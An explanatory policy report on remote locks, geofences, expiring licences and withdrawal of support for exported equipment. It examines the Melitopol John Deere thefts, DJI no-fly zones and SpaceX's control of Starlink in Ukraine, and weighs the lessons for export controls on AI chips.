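# Remote disabling and geofencing of exported equipment: the precedents and what they suggest for AI chips

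## How can a maker control equipment after it has been sold abroad?

Remote disabling means stopping a machine from a distance after it has left the maker's possession. Geofencing means making a product or service work only inside, or only outside, a set area. Both are possible because a modern tractor, phone, drone or satellite dish is partly a computer, which runs the maker's software and often exchanges data with the maker's servers for as long as anyone uses it. A company that sells equipment abroad does not always hand over the software, accounts, keys or supply of spare parts. If it keeps any of these, it keeps some power over the equipment, even in a country where it has no legal recourse.

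Strictly, a "kill switch" is a function built into a product so that someone other than the user can disable it. Newspapers tend to use the term for any power a maker has over equipment it has sold. A company that stops sending spare parts may ruin a machine just as thoroughly, but this is not a kill switch in the strict sense.

The question matters for AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, because the United States restricts their export and wants to prevent diversion, which occurs when a lawfully exported product reaches a user or country that is not allowed to have it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker, announced that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tool to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Stronger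 controls are under discussion.

### Five means of control

The remote lock is the easiest to picture. A maker, dealer or lender sends a command over a mobile or satellite link, and the machine stops working or will not start. If the machine is in contact, this can take moments. If it is not, nothing happens: a tractor in a metal shed, or one whose new owner has pulled out the antenna, goes on running until it next connects, unless its designers made it lock on losing contact. (Some machine tools carry a relocation detector, a sensor that locks the tool when someone moves it, until the maker issues an unlock code. That kind of lock needs no incoming command at all.)

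Most lock commands go to a single unit, but a maker can use the same channel to send one to every unit of a model. Samsung did this in 2016 with the Galaxy Note 7, whose batteries were dangerously unstable. About 93% of American owners had already returned their phones, according to Fortune (2016), and Samsung prepared a software update that would stop the remaining phones from charging or working as mobile devices.

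A geofenced machine must carry a map and a way to find its position. The Chinese drone maker DJI introduced no-fly zones in 2013. *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) explains that the drone compared its GPS position with a stored map, warned the pilot through an app and would not enter the restricted area. *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones* (Schneier, 2015) describes an update for Washington that added a list of coordinates and kept the motors from starting inside a 15-mile zone. The restriction takes effect as soon as the drone reaches the boundary, and it works without an internet connection because the map is already on board.

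A geofence stored on a device fails if the device has no position fix or its map is out of date. iHLS's *The Cost of Limiting Drone's Traveling Abilities* listed ways around DJI's geofence: pilots could turn GPS off, decline the firmware that contained the fence, or buy a modification chip that removed it. A satellite operator can avoid this weakness by enforcing the fence from its own systems and refusing to serve an area, so the user has no map to tamper with.

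Every DJI drone loads the same map of no-fly zones, so whoever edits the map can change the limits for the whole fleet without recalling any drones. DJI extended its zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2017 without any public comment, according to Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017). Engadget doubted that the change would stop fighters who built their own drones from parts. DJI later loosened the system, in Europe in early 2024 and in the United States in early 2025. DJI (2025) announced that from 17 November 2025 it would turn all its remaining no-fly zones into warnings.

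An allowlist, which news reports often call a "whitelist", controls equipment through the network it connects to. The operator keeps a register of approved devices, each device identifies itself when it connects, and the network refuses service to all others. Pakistan has run one for mobile phones since December 2018, registering compliant handsets and eventually blocking the rest, according to the Federal Board of Revenue's *Mobile Devices Regularization*. Ukraine adopted one in February 2026 for terminals of Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX.

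The hard part of sending a lock command is finding the units to stop. An allowlist, which permits service only to registered devices, avoids this problem but requires every legitimate user to register. As soon as the list goes live, every unlisted device in the area loses service, including those of legitimate users who register late. In Ukraine, users waited up to 48 hours after submitting a terminal's details, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How to complete Starlink verification*, though a blocked terminal would work again once it was on the list. Users can't get around the block by staying offline if the device needs the network to be useful, as a satellite terminal does, but a phone that mobile networks refuse can still take photographs and join a Wi-Fi network.

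Keeping a machine offline can defeat a remote lock, because the machine works until it receives a command to stop. It does not defeat an expiring licence, because the machine stops when the licence runs out, and cutting it off from its maker only prevents renewal. The machine needs a new key at intervals, but the key does not have to be sent by radio.

The clearest example is the inexpensive solar home systems that companies in East Africa sell on credit. Angaza's *How Pay-As-You-Go Product Activation Works*, a supplier's account of its own technology, describes a unit with five buttons, a few blinking lights, less than 4 kilobytes of memory and no radio. The customer pays, receives a string of digits on a phone and types it into the unit. Because the unit has no radio, it must check the code itself, whereas a mobile network checks scratch-card top-up codes in its data centre. The unit must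 accept each code only once, reject codes meant for other units, take several codes in any order, and credit more time for a larger payment. The codes must also be too hard to guess, even by a machine that tries them rapidly.

The issuer of a licence that expires can disable a machine only by declining to renew, so the machine keeps working until its last key runs out. A shorter licence gives tighter control but makes more work for honest users. Each key fits one unit, but an issuer that stops issuing keys to a whole country will idle every machine there as its key expires. Lenders sometimes combine expiring keys with remote shutoff. CBS News reported that many of the devices in American cars bought on credit require a new code from the dealer each month and also let the lender shut off the starter remotely if the borrower misses a payment.

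Researchers have proposed the same arrangement for AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) outlines a version in which a cryptographic key unlocks a set amount of computing. Once that is used up, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the key could be delivered on a physical drive to a chip without internet access. It rates a licence added to current chips through firmware as very unlikely to withstand a state's attempts to bypass it.

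In the last of the five, withdrawal of support, the supplier stops providing the updates, parts, data or servicing that the product needs, and the product degrades. A machine that needs new data every day may lose much of its use within a day, while a sturdy one may run for years until a part that only the supplier makes breaks. The supplier doesn't have to send the machine a signal, and taking the machine offline offers no protection because that cuts off updates too. Suppliers usually withdraw support from a customer or a country, though they can also refuse to service a single machine.

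Withdrawing support works only where the user has no other source of help, and makers can use software restrictions to bring that about. John Deere, the American maker of farm machinery, licenses the software on its vehicles on terms that forbid users and independent mechanics to modify it, according to the German broadcaster DW. DW also reported that some American farmers have used pirated Ukrainian versions of the software to get round the limits on repair, so users do depend on the maker, but not completely. Withdrawal is also the hardest of the five methods to prove from outside, because a late shipment of parts looks much the same whether the cause is a shortage or a deliberate decision.

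### Why makers build these functions

Makers developed almost all of these controls for reasons other than foreign policy. Thieves steal farm machinery all over the world, DW reported, and insurers recommend GPS tracking while many manufacturers supply software that disables a stolen vehicle. Other controls build on maintenance tools. The remote monitoring software in pay-as-you-go solar systems collects usage data and identifies faults, according to USAID's *Power Africa PAYGO Guide for Off grid Energy Companies* (2022). A company that has this link for repairs has most of what it needs to lock the equipment remotely. Samsung's motive was a safety recall. DJI updated its geofence after a run of near misses between drones and airliners. A US senator had by then introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in the country, and one lawyer told Leswing that the industry may have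 hoped to hold off "draconian legislation".

Lending is probably the biggest reason remote locks have spread. *Remote Lockouts*, by CGAP, a group that studies finance for poor people, explains that a lender to poor households in remote areas can hardly afford to send someone to repossess a lamp, and that a lock gives the loan some security without the trip. CGAP also reported a survey of 1,327 people in Uganda, in which 63% said that paying in instalments would make them more interested in solar power. The figure fell to 40% once interviewers explained the lockout. Some pointed out that a family without light has to buy kerosene, which leaves less money for the loan.

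It was at first unclear whether lockouts make people pay; the head of one risk analytics firm told CGAP he had seen no data showing that they do. *Digital Collateral*, by Gertler, Green and Wolfram, reports a field experiment with school-fee loans secured by the borrower's solar power system, in which the lockout cut defaults by 19 percentage points. The law can also support lockouts. Under New York's commercial code, a lender whose borrower has defaulted "may render equipment unusable" without removing it, and needs no court order if it can do so without a breach of the peace (*Secured Party's Right to Take Possession after Default*, New York State Senate).

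A lender that can remotely disable a defaulter's car can also disable the car of a borrower who is up to date. The CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, sued a car-loan servicer called USASF and alleged that it had wrongly disabled vehicles at least 7,500 times, when borrowers were not in default or were already in touch about upcoming payments. The regulator says the company did so at least 1,500 times after explicitly promising not to. If those figures are right, the drivers' only protection was the servicer's own procedure, which was poor. A foreign customer whose equipment the maker can lock is in a similar position, and usually has a weaker regulator to turn to.

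### Who can act, who orders and who owns

Reports of a remote shutdown often say that "the company" did it, but the party technically able to act, the party that gave the order and the owner of the equipment can all be different. In the Note 7 recall, Samsung wrote the disabling update and wanted it on every phone from 19 December 2016. Customers owned the phones, but Verizon, the largest American carrier, controlled when its subscribers received the update. It at first declined to send the update because some subscribers had no other phone to switch to. Verizon (2016) then set the date at 5 January, 17 days later than Samsung wanted, so that people could still reach family and emergency services over the holidays.

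States can also be part of this chain. Ukraine's cabinet adopted the resolution behind the Starlink allowlist, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*. SpaceX deactivated terminals under an agreement with the Ukrainian authorities, which Kolomychenko (2026) describes. Neither the government nor SpaceX owned the terminals, and the government needed the company to enforce its rule on those in Russian hands.

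Confusing the roles of dealer, maker and government leads to bad inferences about precedent. In 2022, someone remotely locked farm machines that Russian troops had taken from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol. The Drive (2022) noted that the reports did not identify who had done it, while Farm Equipment (2022), a trade magazine, attributed it to the dealership. If the dealer locked its own stolen stock, it was using the lock as an anti-theft measure. That is weak evidence that a maker would lock machines a foreign customer had paid for, and even weaker evidence that a government could order the maker to do so.

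### How strong the evidence is

Most claims about remote control fall into four grades of evidence. The strongest is an observed use, in which the machines stopped and users or a responsible party confirmed it on the record. Ukraine's allowlist qualifies because the defence ministry announced the blocking and answered questions from its own soldiers and civilians whose terminals had stopped working. The second is a capability that someone has demonstrated but never used on a customer, as when engineers stop a machine on a test bench. This shows that remote disabling is possible, but not whether anyone would do it.

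A capability reported by unnamed sources ranks below that. CNN's account of the Melitopol machines began with a single unnamed contact. Such a report may well be accurate, but readers cannot judge what the source saw or wanted. The lowest grade is suspicion, an inference from what a design would permit. DW mentions the argument that John Deere's vehicles "could also be disabled for any reason", which may be true but is not evidence that anyone has done it.

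Each grade applies to a single claim, and one incident can involve several. For example, there may be strong evidence that a harvester would not start, but only a guess about who locked it. Claims from lawsuits are hard to grade on this scale. The CFPB is a named public body and its counts are precise, but they are allegations until a court accepts them or the company admits them.

A maker's denial that its equipment has a kill switch also needs to be treated with care. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company's statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia knows its own chips better than anyone, but it also has foreign sales to protect. Its statement is therefore stronger evidence than a rumour but weaker than an independent inspection.

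## Who locked the farm machines taken from Melitopol, and did it work?

Russian forces occupied Melitopol, a city in the farming country of south-eastern Ukraine, in early March 2022. Over the following weeks, soldiers emptied the local branch of Agrotek, a Ukrainian dealer in John Deere machinery. Fylyppov and Lister's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* (CNN, 1 May 2022) reports that the soldiers first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder, then came back for the rest. In all they took 27 pieces of machinery worth nearly $5 million, including combines worth $300,000 each. Rival groups of soldiers came at different times of day. A camera recorded one of their flatbed trucks with a white "Z", the mark of the Russian invasion force, painted on it.

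Some of the machines went only to a nearby village. Others travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, a republic in southern Russia, and people in Ukraine used the machines' GPS to track them to the village of Zakhan Yurt. When the thieves tried to start the harvesters there, CNN's contact said, they "could not even turn them on", because someone had locked them remotely. By the time CNN published, the machines appeared to be on a farm near Grozny, the Chechen capital.

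### One contact and many headlines

Almost all of this comes from one Ukrainian businessman in the Melitopol area, whom CNN did not name for safety reasons. His details are specific, which makes the story more credible, but the article quotes nobody from Agrotek or Deere, and nobody who had seen the machines in Chechnya. GPS tracking explains how someone in Ukraine could know where the harvesters were, but not how the businessman knew what the thieves discovered on arrival or what they did next.

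One other source partly supports this account. DW found that Agrotek-Invest, the dealer, had posted on Facebook several times over two months about thefts of its equipment, which included Deere harvesters and machines made by the Swedish firm Väderstad. Commenting on the posts, Väderstad said the machines had been remotely locked. It is the only named company reported to have confirmed a lock, but DW's summary doesn't make clear whether it meant its own machines or all of them.

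The video that circulated with the story is not useful evidence about the Melitopol machines. Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* (2022) embedded the footage, which shows tractors, a sprayer and combines on lorries under police escort. But the Ukrainian caption places the theft in the Donetsk region, and some of the combines are made by Claas, a competitor of Deere.

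It is also unclear how many machines the lock stopped. CNN reported in its opening lines that the thieves could not use any of the equipment, but the contact's quoted words cover only the harvesters that reached Chechnya. A photo caption in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (Reichenberger, 2022), an article for the farm news service DTN, claims only that "some of the equipment" was disabled. Nobody reported on the condition of the machines left in the village near Melitopol. The evidence supports little more than the claim that some harvesters would not start, which is far short of the popular version, in which 27 tractors and combines were all disabled in Chechnya.

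### Who sent the command?

Reports disagree about who locked the machines. Entrepreneur's *John Deere Remotely Disables Tractors Stolen in Ukraine by Russian Troops* credits the manufacturer. The Washington Times (2022) and Farm Equipment credit the dealership. Telishevska, in *Russia has taken stolen harvesters from Melitopol to Chechnya*, credits "the owners". All four rely on the CNN report, which never identifies who sent the command, so they are not independent evidence of who did. The Drive asked Deere and DTN asked the major manufacturers, but neither outlet had an answer when it published.

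Deere's own documents are a better guide, because they show who would normally control JDLink, the subscription data link, on an unsold machine. John Deere's (2018) subscription contract for a territory including Ukraine and Russia allows the customer to be a dealer, who must then report any misuse directly to Deere. John Deere's *JDLink Subscription Agreement* (2020), a later form for Europe and the Commonwealth of Independent States except Russia, also treats the dealer as the subscriber if the dealer owns the terminal. Guidance on John Deere's Canadian site describes staff moving a terminal from one of Deere's own accounts to the dealer's. If Ukraine worked the same way, Agrotek would have held the accounts for most of its stock, and Deere may have held some of them.

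The 2018 contract also requires customers to tell Deere immediately if someone steals the hardware. Subscriptions lasted two years, so newer terms may have applied by 2022, but they probably kept a similar rule. Deere therefore probably learned of the theft early.

Agrotek most likely decided to lock the machines. It had lost the property, knew which units were missing, and was publicising the thefts. It is not known whether its own staff sent the command or asked Deere or another supplier to send it. There is no sign that any government was involved.

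### How the link works, and what it leaves unexplained

A machine with JDLink carries a gateway, a box containing a processor, a mobile modem with a SIM card, and a GPS receiver. The gateway sends the machine's position, engine hours and fault codes to Deere's server, and the account holder sees them on a website. According to John Deere's 2016 operator's manual, *JDLink Modular Telematics Gateway 4G LTE, Service ADVISOR Remote, and Ethernet Switch*, the gateway sleeps for up to seven days after the driver turns the key off, and calls in at scheduled times. After that it hibernates and cannot send or receive until someone turns the key on again. Where mobile coverage is poor, an optional satellite module takes over, and messages can take up to 25 hours to arrive.

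An owner could track a machine on the back of a truck and send it commands for about a week after its engine last ran. A command sent later would wait until somebody turned the key. Loading a combine onto a flatbed normally means driving it up a ramp, so the harvesters probably still worked when they left Melitopol and locked either on the road or at the first attempt to start them in Chechnya. That fits the contact's story, though nobody has confirmed it.

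However, the manual does not list a remote engine lock among JDLink's functions. The owner can draw a geofence on a map or set a curfew, but if the machine crosses the line or starts during the curfew, the system only sends an email or text message. Dealers can send new software to most of a machine's controllers, and in principle such software could stop an engine. But the person in the cab has to accept both the download and the installation, which can take 40 minutes, and a thief has no reason to do so. Deere can update the firmware of the gateway, the machine's communications box, without anyone's consent, but the gateway does not run the engine.

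The documented system explains well how the machines were tracked, but hardly explains how they were locked. Deere may have added a lock between 2016 and 2022, or left one out of the manual, which warns that it may not cover every function. The lock could also have been a separate product. DW reported that someone remotely activated "anti-theft devices" on the machinery, but did not specify who made them.

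Locks of this kind exist elsewhere in the industry. Bobcat, which makes compact construction machines, sells one to subscribers of its tracking service. According to Construction Equipment Guide, the owner finds the machine on a map and chooses to disable it. The engine then won't start if it is off, and drops to reduced power if it is running, presumably because stopping a working machine suddenly could hurt someone.

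### Did the lock work?

If the contact was right, the lock kept the thieves from using the harvesters when they arrived. It did not return the harvesters to Agrotek or stop the looting, which went on for weeks until the dealership was empty. A lock deters thieves who know about it beforehand, but these thieves apparently learned of it only after moving the harvesters 700 miles.

They also had ways to recover some of the value. The contact told CNN that the hijackers seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the protection, and that even harvesters sold for spare parts would bring in some money. DW cited experts who thought someone could hack the software and get the machines running again. Whoever holds the machine has a big advantage, because the owner can only send messages, while the holder can unplug the gateway, swap controllers between the stolen units, and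 keep trying for as long as it takes.

Nobody is known to have published a follow-up on whether the machines ran again. The last reliable information about their condition dates from early May 2022, before the harvest. The lock may have held permanently or for only a few weeks, and these outcomes would support very different conclusions about how well remote locks withstand a determined holder with state backing.

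### What Deere did to its customers in Russia

Deere's treatment of the machines it had sold legally in Russia is a better test of a maker's willingness to disable exported equipment. Deere had good reason to cut ties with Russia and did so in stages. Power Progress' *Deere suspends machine shipments to Russia* (2022), published on 11 March, reports that Deere stopped shipping machines there about two weeks earlier and later stopped shipments to Belarus. According to its own statement, Deere let its Russian dealership contracts lapse in November 2022 and sold its financial services business there in the second quarter of its 2023 financial year. Leave Russia, a database of corporate exits run by the KSE Institute, records that a new owner took over the remaining company, John Deere Rus, in June 2024.

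There is no known report of Deere locking a machine lawfully owned by a Russian farmer, and the company's statement does not mention disabling anything. Isolated cases could have gone unreported, since a local dispute over a disabled tractor might never reach the national press. But locking Deere machines across Russia would have idled equipment on many farms at once and been very hard to keep quiet.

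Deere had a contractual way to restrict Russian users. The 2018 contract for JDLink, its telematics service, allowed it to end the service immediately, without a refund, if it was used on a stolen device or by people in an embargoed country. Deere could also end the service for any reason on 30 days' notice. Whether it invoked these clauses in Russia is unknown. Even if it did, the contract covers only the data service, so a farmer would lose the map and remote diagnosis but could still harvest. Ending the service would also have closed the channel Deere needed to send any later command.

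Deere's known actions in Russia are closer to a withdrawal of support. Dealers use Deere's diagnostic software to read fault codes and reprogram controllers, so a farmer whose dealer lost its contract probably found some repairs harder. That kind of pressure builds slowly, and it began about nine months after shipments stopped. Disabling tractors would also have put Deere's assets in Russia at risk. Leave Russia values them at $217 million, and the government might well have seized them in response.

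### Protecting an owner and overriding one

Agrotek had lost possession of the harvesters but still legally owned them, except perhaps any that Deere had supplied on consignment. Either way, the lock gave a little control back to the owner, who wanted the machines stopped. The people it cut off were thieves whom no court outside Russia was likely to protect.

Locking a tractor that a Russian farmer had paid for would take control away from its owner, the reverse of what happened in Melitopol. The maker would have to find a legal basis, cut off a customer who had broken no agreement, and explain itself to other foreign buyers worried that they would be next. None of these obstacles arose in Melitopol, so the case cannot show whether a maker would go ahead despite them.

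Some uses fall in between, such as when a dealer rents out a Bobcat machine and uses the company's lock to stop it if the renter breaks the rental terms. The dealer owns the machine, but the renter has a right to use it, and they may disagree about whether anyone has broken the terms. The lock lets the dealer stop the machine before anyone else has heard the dispute. The car-loan servicer accused of wrongly disabling thousands of vehicles had the same kind of power over drivers.

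Doctorow (2022), in *About those kill-switched Ukrainian tractors*, thinks the distinction offers little comfort. He credits the dealership with the lock, and argues that if Deere's authorised technicians can disable any tractor anywhere, so can anyone who hacks, bribes or blackmails one of them, including Russian hackers. He accepts that a device without a kill switch is slightly more attractive to thieves, but considers the risks the switch creates far larger. He has a point about the machine itself, because a valid remote command locks a harvester whether the owner, the maker or an intruder sends it. Only the security of the accounts and keys stops an intruder from sending one.

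The argument depends on a switch that can disable "any tractor or combine, anywhere in the world," but Melitopol does not establish that one exists. It is a single, thinly sourced incident in which some harvesters were locked. Doctorow traces the technology to locks that stop an engine from accepting a new part until a technician enters a code. Farmers have good reason to resent this, but the locks work inside the machine and do not show that anyone can stop it from another country.

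For AI chips, the difference between protecting and overriding an owner matters most in cases of diversion. If someone steals chips from a warehouse, the owner will probably want them locked, as Agrotek did. But smuggled chips often come from a buyer who resold them willingly, so there may be no robbed owner to request a lock. The maker or a government would then have to order one against the wishes of whoever paid for the chips.

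## Who decided where Starlink worked in Ukraine from 2022 to 2025?

Nobody has established who sent the lock command to the Melitopol harvesters. There is less doubt about who switched Starlink service on or off, because the terminals don't work without satellites that only SpaceX controls. The company turned the service on over Ukraine in February 2022, within ten hours of a public request from Mykhailo Fedorov, a deputy prime minister. By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals, according to Reuters (2025), and its army used them to talk to commanders, fly drones and aim artillery. The disputes are about who decided where the terminals would work, and why.

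### Cells, terminals and a moving front line

SpaceX can restrict Starlink service by area. Its satellites point narrow beams at ground cells about 20 km across, and the network can reassign them every 15 seconds, as Morgan, Komodromos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Pseudorange-Based PNT with Starlink*. If SpaceX gives a cell no beam, every dish in that cell loses service, regardless of who owns the dish.

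SpaceX can also block individual terminals. A dish works out its own position to join the network. Until recently owners could read that position too, to within about 20 metres, but Morgan and colleagues note that SpaceX has withdrawn their access. An operator that knows a dish's location and identity can refuse it service while serving the one next to it. A board of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that oversees radio frequencies, reached the same conclusion. ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic* records that Starlink had found and disabled more than 2,500 terminals operating illegally in one area.

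The board was dealing with a complaint from Iran, which has objected since at least 2023 to unlicensed dishes on its territory. Norway, which registered the satellite system with the ITU, has refused to make the operator disable the dishes, and the United States disputes the board's authority. The board admits that it cannot suspend the system's frequencies. A government that controls its territory therefore still needs the cooperation of SpaceX, or of a state with power over SpaceX, to control Starlink there.

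Neither kind of fence works well with a moving front line. If SpaceX fences by cell alone, it has to serve both armies or neither in each cell the front crosses, and every 100 km of front crosses at least five. A fence at the last known line cuts off Ukrainian troops as they advance, when they most need to communicate, while a fence further out serves any Russian soldiers with a dish. SpaceX could move the fence with the troops only if Ukraine told it about advances that were still secret. Roman Sinicyn, whose charity donates terminals to the army, said in October 2022 that dishes were failing in places freed so recently that nobody had announced it yet.

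Restricting service by terminal would let a Ukrainian unit stay connected when it moved across the line, but only if SpaceX knew which terminals were Ukrainian. It had no full list of them until the allowlist of February 2026. Even then, a captured terminal would keep working until someone reported it.

Some outside evidence suggests that SpaceX did geofence Starlink in Ukraine. *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems* (2024) used Apple's database of router locations to map 3,722 Starlink routers seen in Ukraine, and the map shows the outline of the Donbas front line. The outline is limited evidence of a geofence, since most Ukrainian owners would have been on the Ukrainian side anyway. One router did appear in occupied Crimea, but this doesn't show that Starlink worked there, because a router can broadcast Wi-Fi without a satellite connection.

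Unlike a Starlink dish, an AI chip can keep working without a connection to its maker, so Starlink is a poor guide to how hard it would be to disable a chip.

### The refusal near Crimea

In September 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea, which Russia had seized in 2014. In a biography of Elon Musk published a year later, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk, who runs SpaceX, had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast, and that the drones lost their signal and washed ashore.

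Musk objected at once, saying that SpaceX had never activated Starlink in the area and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to activate it all the way to Sevastopol (Snopes, 2023). Isaacson then corrected his account in a post that Fortune (2023) reproduced. He wrote that he had misunderstood his conversations with Musk and thought Musk had set the policy on the night of the attack, whereas Musk "now says" it was already in place. Both the original account and the correction rely on what Musk told him.

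The corrected accounts still differ slightly on whether Musk turned coverage off. Mediaite's *Walter Isaacson Corrects Reporting on Elon Musk Cutting Ukrainian Military's Access* reports that The Washington Post, which had printed an extract, told readers that Musk "had already disabled" coverage near the coast before the attack. Musk says there was no coverage to disable. Both sides now accept that the Ukrainians asked for coverage during the operation and that Musk personally refused.

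Musk explained that if he had agreed, SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation", as another Fortune (2023) article reports. He broke no military contract by refusing, because SpaceX had none for Ukraine at the time and was providing terminals free of charge, according to Copp (2023), in *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?*

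In October 2022, Ian Bremmer, who runs a political risk consultancy, told clients that Musk had described refusing Ukrainian requests for coverage in Crimea. Musk replied, "Nobody should trust Bremmer," according to the Financial Times' *Starlink system being used in Ukraine*. Musk confirmed the refusal in September 2023.

### The shutdown around Kherson

The Kherson shutdown is more serious, if Reuters has it right, because it cut coverage that soldiers were already using. In late September 2022, Ukraine was retaking this southern region. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk instructed Michael Nicolls, a senior engineer, to cut coverage in areas including Kherson and parts of Donetsk. "We have to do this," Nicolls told colleagues, according to one of them. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and the hexagonal cells went dark on an internal map. One source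 dated the shutdown to 30 September, and the other two to around then. Before the shutdown, they said, coverage had reached Ukraine's pre-invasion border with Russia.

Drones watching Russian forces went dark and artillery units struggled to aim. In *Elon Musk's Shadow Rule* (Farrow, 2023), a signals soldier said commanders had to drive towards the fighting to get within radio range of their own units. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces told Reuters that the blackout had kept troops from surrounding a Russian position at Beryslav, but Ukraine later took both Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

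A SpaceX spokesperson called the Reuters report "inaccurate", without naming an error, and pointed to an earlier statement of the company's commitment to Ukraine. Musk and Nicolls did not respond. In March 2025, Musk had written, "We would never do such a thing."

The outages are well documented. The Financial Times reported them at the time, in a story republished by Obshchaya Gazeta as *Ukrainian forces report Starlink outages during push against Russia*, and two named people who were in southern Ukraine described them to Reuters. The evidence for Musk's order is weaker. It comes from three insiders who could describe an engineer's words and an internal map. That is much stronger than the single contact behind the Melitopol story, but all three are anonymous and nobody has published a document confirming the order.

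The motive is less certain still. The three insiders believed that Musk feared a nuclear response from Russia, a fear some senior US officials shared. Sinicyn thought SpaceX was trying to keep Russian troops off the network. A soldier could not have told which motive was behind an outage, because either way his dish would stop working as he crossed the line. Western officials also said that Russian jamming could explain some of the failures. One Ukrainian official doubted this because service came back so quickly. Dishes that were not working on Friday 7 October worked again by Sunday morning, after the Financial Times had published its first story. It isn't clear who ordered the restoration, if anyone did.

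One order probably does not explain every outage. The first Financial Times story described failures "in recent weeks", some of them far to the north-east in Kharkiv and Luhansk, while two military sources said their terminals were working in newly freed parts of Kherson. Witnesses also disagree about how long the disruption lasted. Taras Tymochko, a signals specialist, told Reuters it lasted several hours, while Maryna Tsirkun, a drone expert, said several days. They may have been in different cells or had different problems.

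Users have little chance of telling whether an outage is deliberate or a fault. In July 2025 an internal software failure at SpaceX took Starlink down worldwide for several hours, and a Ukrainian commander posted that it was down "across the entire front". The outage wasn't aimed at Ukraine, but it affected Ukrainian soldiers as badly as a deliberate shutdown would have.

### The bill, and the limits on drones

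SpaceX also used the threat of a cut-off to seek payment. In September 2022 it wrote to the Pentagon that it could not fund terminals in Ukraine indefinitely. It estimated the cost at about $400 million a year and said it would end the service if the Pentagon did not pay, Farrow reports. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy, called Musk to ask for a few weeks to draw up a contract. Musk agreed to wait, after telling Kahl that he could see "the entire war unfolding" on a map of Starlink activity. In mid-October he announced that SpaceX would keep funding the service.

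The next restriction concerned how Ukraine used the terminals. On 8 February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told a conference in Washington that Starlink "was never intended to be weaponized" and that Ukraine had used it in ways "not part of any agreement" (C4ISRNET, 2023). She said SpaceX had taken steps to stop Ukraine's military from using Starlink to control drones (Roulette, 2023, *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones*). She did not say what the steps were, when they began or who had ordered them. Reuters later tried to find out whether the Kherson shutdown was one of these steps, but could not.

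Shotwell's statement is the best evidence of deliberate restriction in the whole period because it is an on-the-record admission by a senior executive. The restriction's effect is less clear. Soon after the statement, Fedorov told a Ukrainian news site that all the terminals in the country worked properly. He had reason to sound content, since Ukraine depended on SpaceX's goodwill, but Ukrainian forces did continue to fit Starlink antennas to sea drones and bomber drones. Either the limits were narrow, or Ukrainian engineers got round them, or SpaceX stopped enforcing them.

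### What the Pentagon bought

During the outages of 2022, the Pentagon had no contract it could enforce against Musk's SpaceX. "It wasn't like we could hold him in breach of contract or something," a senior defence official told Farrow. Kahl wanted an agreement that would at least stop Musk "from turning off the switch altogether".

The Pentagon confirmed its first contract on 1 June 2023, according to Inquirer's *SpaceX's Starlink wins Pentagon contract for satellite services to Ukraine* (2023). Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that it was worth $23 million and would run until May 2024. SpaceX had said it needed $400 million a year, so the contract can hardly have paid for the whole service. Quilty Space, a research firm, told Reuters in 2025 that the Pentagon had an ongoing $537 million agreement for satellite communications in Ukraine.

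Some of the money bought access to Starshield, an encrypted military version of Starlink that is harder to jam. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine's Access to Starshield* (2024) reported a contract that extended this access to 2,500 terminals already in Ukraine, on top of 500 that had it before. Those 3,000 were about 6% of the terminals Ukraine had received by April 2025. Poland had bought some 25,000, about half the total, and paid for their subscriptions.

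The contracts gave the US government influence over Starlink service that it had lacked in 2022. If SpaceX cut off a terminal paid for under the contracts, the Pentagon could claim that the company had broken an agreement. The strength of that claim would depend on terms that neither party has published. They may require SpaceX to serve troops who cross the front line, or they may let the company alone decide where terminals work. Ukrainian officials told Farrow in 2023 that they had seen no further interruptions. This is encouraging, but it could also be because Musk had lost interest in the matter.

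After the Crimea story broke, US Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said that a military relying on commercial systems in wartime needs assurances that they will be available. According to Copp, US officials had not previously focused on whether contracts should say that a supplier's service could be used in combat.

Ukraine gained less from the arrangement. No published agreement gives it a right of its own to the service, so its access came to depend partly on what the US government wanted. The Pentagon asked Musk to leave Starlink on in 2022, but by early 2025, under a different administration, American officials were reportedly talking about turning it off.

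### The warning during the minerals talks

In February 2025 the Trump administration was pressing Ukraine for a share of its mineral wealth as repayment for wartime aid. Three sources told Shalal and Roulette (*US could cut Ukraine's access to Starlink internet services over minerals*) that after President Volodymyr Zelensky turned down a first proposal from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, American negotiators raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink. One of the sources, who had been briefed on the talks, said the subject came up again when Zelensky met Keith Kellogg, the US envoy, and that the Americans told Ukraine it faced "imminent shutoff" without a deal.

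Musk called the report false and accused Reuters of lying, but offered no evidence, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Musk denies US threat to cut Starlink over Ukraine minerals deal*. The White House, the Pentagon, SpaceX and the Ukrainian embassy did not immediately comment. Musk was in a position to know what SpaceX intended. It is less clear that he knew what Kellogg said in Kyiv, although he was advising Trump at the time. The most specific claim, that a shutoff was imminent, comes from one unnamed person who learned of it from a briefing.

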